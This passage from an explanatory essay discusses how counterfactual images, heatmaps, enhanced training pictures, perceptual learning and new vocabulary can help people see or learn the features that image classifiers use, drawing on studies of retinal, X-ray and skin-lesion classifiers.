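1. Train a generator to rebuild each picture from a list of numbers. During training, penalise it if the classifier responds differently to the rebuilt picture and the original.
2. Raise and lower each number separately, and measure how the classifier's answer changes.
3. Pick the number with the largest average effect. Set aside the pictures for which that change is enough, and repeat the search on the rest.

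The result is a short list of changes that people can inspect one at a time. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the list included changing the shape of the eyes, opening or closing the mouth, and making the ears more or less pointed.

For retinal photographs, the generator had to be trained with the classifier, which detected swelling at the centre of the retina in people with diabetes. A generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy-looking eyes, and making its ten most influential changes never altered the classifier's answer. When the classifier was included in the training, ten changes or fewer altered the answer for every picture tested. Pictures of cats and dogs needed more changes because the animals differ in so many ways. Ten changes altered the answer for only 25% of these pictures, and 40 altered it for 94%.

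People could recognise the changes. After watching a pair of animations, they saw animations of two different changes and chose the one that matched the pair. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other participants described changes to faces, cats and dogs in up to four words. For all but one change, all the descriptions had a word in common. The researchers did not run these tests on retinal photographs, where the changes may be harder to name.

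One classifier judged whether a person looked young or old, and everyone described the change that most influenced its answer as "glasses". Older people wear glasses more often, but glasses do not cause aging. A counterfactual image shows what affects the classifier's answer, which may have little to do with what the classifier is supposed to detect.

### Eyeliner and collarbones

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight medical tasks and showed the results to a panel that included doctors, engineers and social scientists. Some of the changes StylEx made to the images were known signs of disease, such as spokes in the lens for cataracts and narrow retinal arteries for high blood pressure. This is good evidence that the method can find real signs.

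It also found that make-up affected a classifier that used photographs of the outside of the eye to detect low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Thicker eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict a low level. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and adding eyeliner also made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was female. This makes the half-serious suggestion that Poplin's network detected mascara more plausible.

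One clue to sex in retinal photographs was also doubtful. Making the blood vessels behind the retina more visible pushed the classifier towards "male", but earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel thought the men and women in this dataset might differ in eye length or pigment in ways that men and women elsewhere do not. Anyone can see the clue in the altered pictures, but people who learned it might do worse on photographs from another hospital.

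A classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays was less likely to predict "Black" when the collarbones were higher. Collarbones tend to look higher in X-rays taken at the bedside with portable machines. The expert panel had expected the opposite result because it thought Black patients would have more bedside X-rays. It then suggested that White patients might be overrepresented among the bedside X-rays in this dataset. That may be right, but it needs a separate test, because the experts could have used bedside X-rays to explain either result.

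In some cases, the method made a feature visible to the experts, who clearly saw a difference in the animation but could not describe or explain it.

### Why a heatmap may not help

Heatmaps are simpler than counterfactual images, but they leave more for people to work out. Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Human Perception*, trained a network to identify sex from X-rays of the hand and wrist. It was right for 95.9% of 1,531 people aged 5 to 70. Two radiologists then judged 50 of the X-rays that the network had classified correctly with complete confidence. The one with 15 years of experience scored 58%, and the one still in training scored 46%.

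The radiologists next studied other X-rays labelled with the person's sex, along with heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the network. One studied 70 and the other 120. They found no consistent difference between the sexes. When they judged the original 50 X-rays again, they scored 58% and 42%.

The way such a heatmap is calculated helps to explain why it was so little help. The last layer of this network that still keeps track of location measures 512 features at each place in the image. The heatmap multiplies each measurement by the weight the network gives it and adds the results:

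heat = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₁₂f₅₁₂

This sum reduces many numbers to one, as a cone does when it adds up light of different wavelengths. A bright spot over a joint could mean that the network responded to the width of the gap, the density of the bone or the texture at its edge, so a radiologist who looked there would still have to guess what to look for. The heatmaps most often highlighted joints at the base of the palm in women's X-rays and the joint between the two forearm bones near the wrist in men's.

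The paper's title claims more than the experiment shows. The more experienced radiologist scored 58% on only 50 X-rays, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. Yune and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers identified the sex of adults with 91% accuracy from eight measurements of hand bones. A lesson on those measurements might have helped the radiologists more than the heatmaps did. Size is less likely to explain the network's success with young children, since most differences between male and female skeletons develop at puberty. But the X-rays all came from one institution's records, so the network may have relied partly on an artefact.

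Delavari's group faced the same difficulty in its 2025 study of diabetic eyes. The heatmaps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. The group suggests that diabetes may damage the eye differently in the two sexes, but acknowledges that the heatmaps do not show which signs of disease, if any, the network used.

Delavari and colleagues (2023) made better use of similar images. They used them only to get ideas for 14 differences, which they then measured. This was slower than trusting a heatmap, but it produced testable claims, such as "men's vessels have more branches", instead of vague guidance like "look at the blood vessels".

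### Training with enhanced pictures

The lesson based on those measurements raised people's scores on ordinary retinal photographs from about chance to about 66%. But both the ophthalmologists and the novices received the lesson, so the experiment cannot show how much they would have learned from practice alone.

*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) included such a comparison. The researchers used a robust network's score for the correct category in two ways. The score predicted how easily people would recognise a photograph, so they could use it to choose easy examples. They could also adjust the pixels to raise the score, which made the picture look more typical of its category. In a preliminary test, 62 people saw photographs of animals for 17 milliseconds each and identified 75% of the originals and up to 84% of the enhanced versions. Standard tools for improving contrast and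 lighting did not help.

The main experiments taught people to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. Participants saw 128 training pictures and learned the right answer after each one. The early pictures were easy and enhanced. The enhancement then faded, and the last 32 were unaltered and of any difficulty. Participants then took a test on 40 new, unaltered pictures, without feedback.

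There were about 30 people in most groups, and about 60 in the groups that trained on ordinary pictures of moths or skin lesions. Their average scores were:

| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in mixed order | 53% | 39% |
| Easier on average, in mixed order | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced and easier at first (the full method) | 60% | 47% |

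Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The paper's headline gain of 33% to 72% is the relative increase in how far people scored above chance. For moths, that margin rose from 22 percentage points to 35. The gain was smallest for colon tissue. People who trained with the full method also finished 20% to 23% sooner.

The learning therefore carried over to unaltered pictures, so people trained on enhanced pictures must have learned something that also occurs in ordinary ones. But people learned almost as much from easy, unaltered pictures, and the full method was not significantly better than either enhancement or easy examples alone. Enhancement may mainly provide clearer examples when a collection has too few.

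People probably did not learn to see anything previously invisible. The enhancements enlarged the spots on a moth's wings and made the border of a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, more irregular. People can see both features in ordinary photographs, and dermatologists already look for irregular borders. Robust networks also make little use of the fragile patterns that people are least likely to see, so this method is poorly suited to revealing them.

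Enhancement can also teach people the wrong thing. Strong enhancement made all harmless moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, although real ones vary. Most of the skin photographs showed pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that the network might exaggerate features that are less typical of melanoma on darker skin. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so learners could have learned a quirk of the collection and still scored well.

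### Learning without an explanation

People can learn some visual categories without being told what distinguishes them. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* gives the example of telling men's faces from women's, which people do by combining many clues, such as the distances between facial features and the contrast between the lips and the skin. Each clue is unreliable, and most people would struggle to list them. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* describes training that relies on this ability. Learners judge many examples and find out whether they were right, and they can improve even without consciously knowing which clues they are using.

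Such training may teach people to recognise sex differences in the retina better than a list of features would, because the evidence suggests that there are many small differences. Chick sexers had one good feature that a teacher could explain. The people in the online retinal quiz practised with feedback on only 50 photographs, which may have been far too few.

Such a skill can take hours of practice to learn. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, people spent about nine hours judging mammograms, with feedback after each of 6,470 views. They learned to recognise a general impression of abnormality, even in mammograms with no distinct lump, such as those of the opposite breast or from before the cancer became visible. A neural network did much worse on these images, sometimes no better than guessing. But people varied in how much they learned,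 and they lost much of the skill if they stopped practising.

A radiologist who has learned in this way may be right more often but still be unable to tell a colleague why.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for the concepts machines use. Machines divide up the world differently than people do, so a familiar word can be misleading. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Likewise, if the vision feature that Qin and colleagues called "dog rose" had a made-up name, it would be less surprising that the feature also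 responds to rose hips.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words are not enough, even though people can describe a new concept at whatever length it requires, because long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would not easily come up with the word "houseboat". A good new word must be specific enough to inform but general enough to use in many situations. "High-low frequency detector" arguably meets that standard, although it consists entirely of old words.

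Their own experiments used language models rather than images or human learners. They added new words to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Including one of the words in a request controlled the length of the answers, and including another made them more varied. This shows that a machine can learn a new word for something people want, but the experiments did not address the separate problem of teaching people a word for something a machine detects.

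The best evidence Hewitt and colleagues offer on that problem comes from chess. In a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues, four top grandmasters learned concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. But a chess player can see every piece on the board, so the grandmasters had only overlooked these concepts. A word might help people in the same way with a visual feature they can point to but not describe. If a pattern is too faint to see, a word would let people talk about it but not find it in a picture. Hewitt and colleagues themselves say that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

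Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are well suited to finding features that nobody has named yet, although simpler methods often do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect. Researchers can check which of an autoencoder's features predict something of interest.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance, though the concept itself may be familiar. For instance, a researcher might find that surprise predicts how many people click on a headline. Most of their evidence also comes from text, which is already made of words.

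In one procedure, a language model reads the texts that most activate a feature and proposes a description. It then uses the description to label other texts, and researchers check how well the labels match the feature's activity. A similar procedure for images would probably describe a feature badly if no suitable words existed, but the check could reveal this. If a feature predicts a patient's sex well but every proposed description fails the check, it would be a good candidate for closer study and perhaps a new word.

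### Seeing a feature or a picture of its measurement

A program can make any feature it measures visible. For example, it could add a red border to every grey picture in which the detector found the hidden pattern of 10,000 slightly lighter and darker pixels. People would then identify those pictures almost perfectly, but they would be relying on the border and still could not see the pattern. The pigeons that classified heart videos only when an overlay marked the relevant part had probably also learned to respond to the overlay rather than to the heart itself.

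A video with a magnified pulse shows much more about the measurement than a red border does, because viewers can see where and when the skin changes colour. But the change they see is about 100 times as large as the real one, so we should not expect them to then see the pulse in a friend's face. Researchers could test this by showing people pairs of ordinary videos, one with the pulse digitally removed, before and after they watch magnified examples.

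The people who trained on enhanced images of moths did better on unaltered photographs, so they had learned to use something in the moths themselves.

For many purposes, a picture of a measurement is enough. A nurse who wants to know a baby's heart rate does not need to see the pulse in the baby's skin. Such a picture is less helpful to a doctor who wants to check whether a classifier is right. If the classifier has treated eyeliner as a sign of anaemia, a display of its answer will repeat the mistake, but a doctor who can find the feature in the original photograph may notice that it is make-up.
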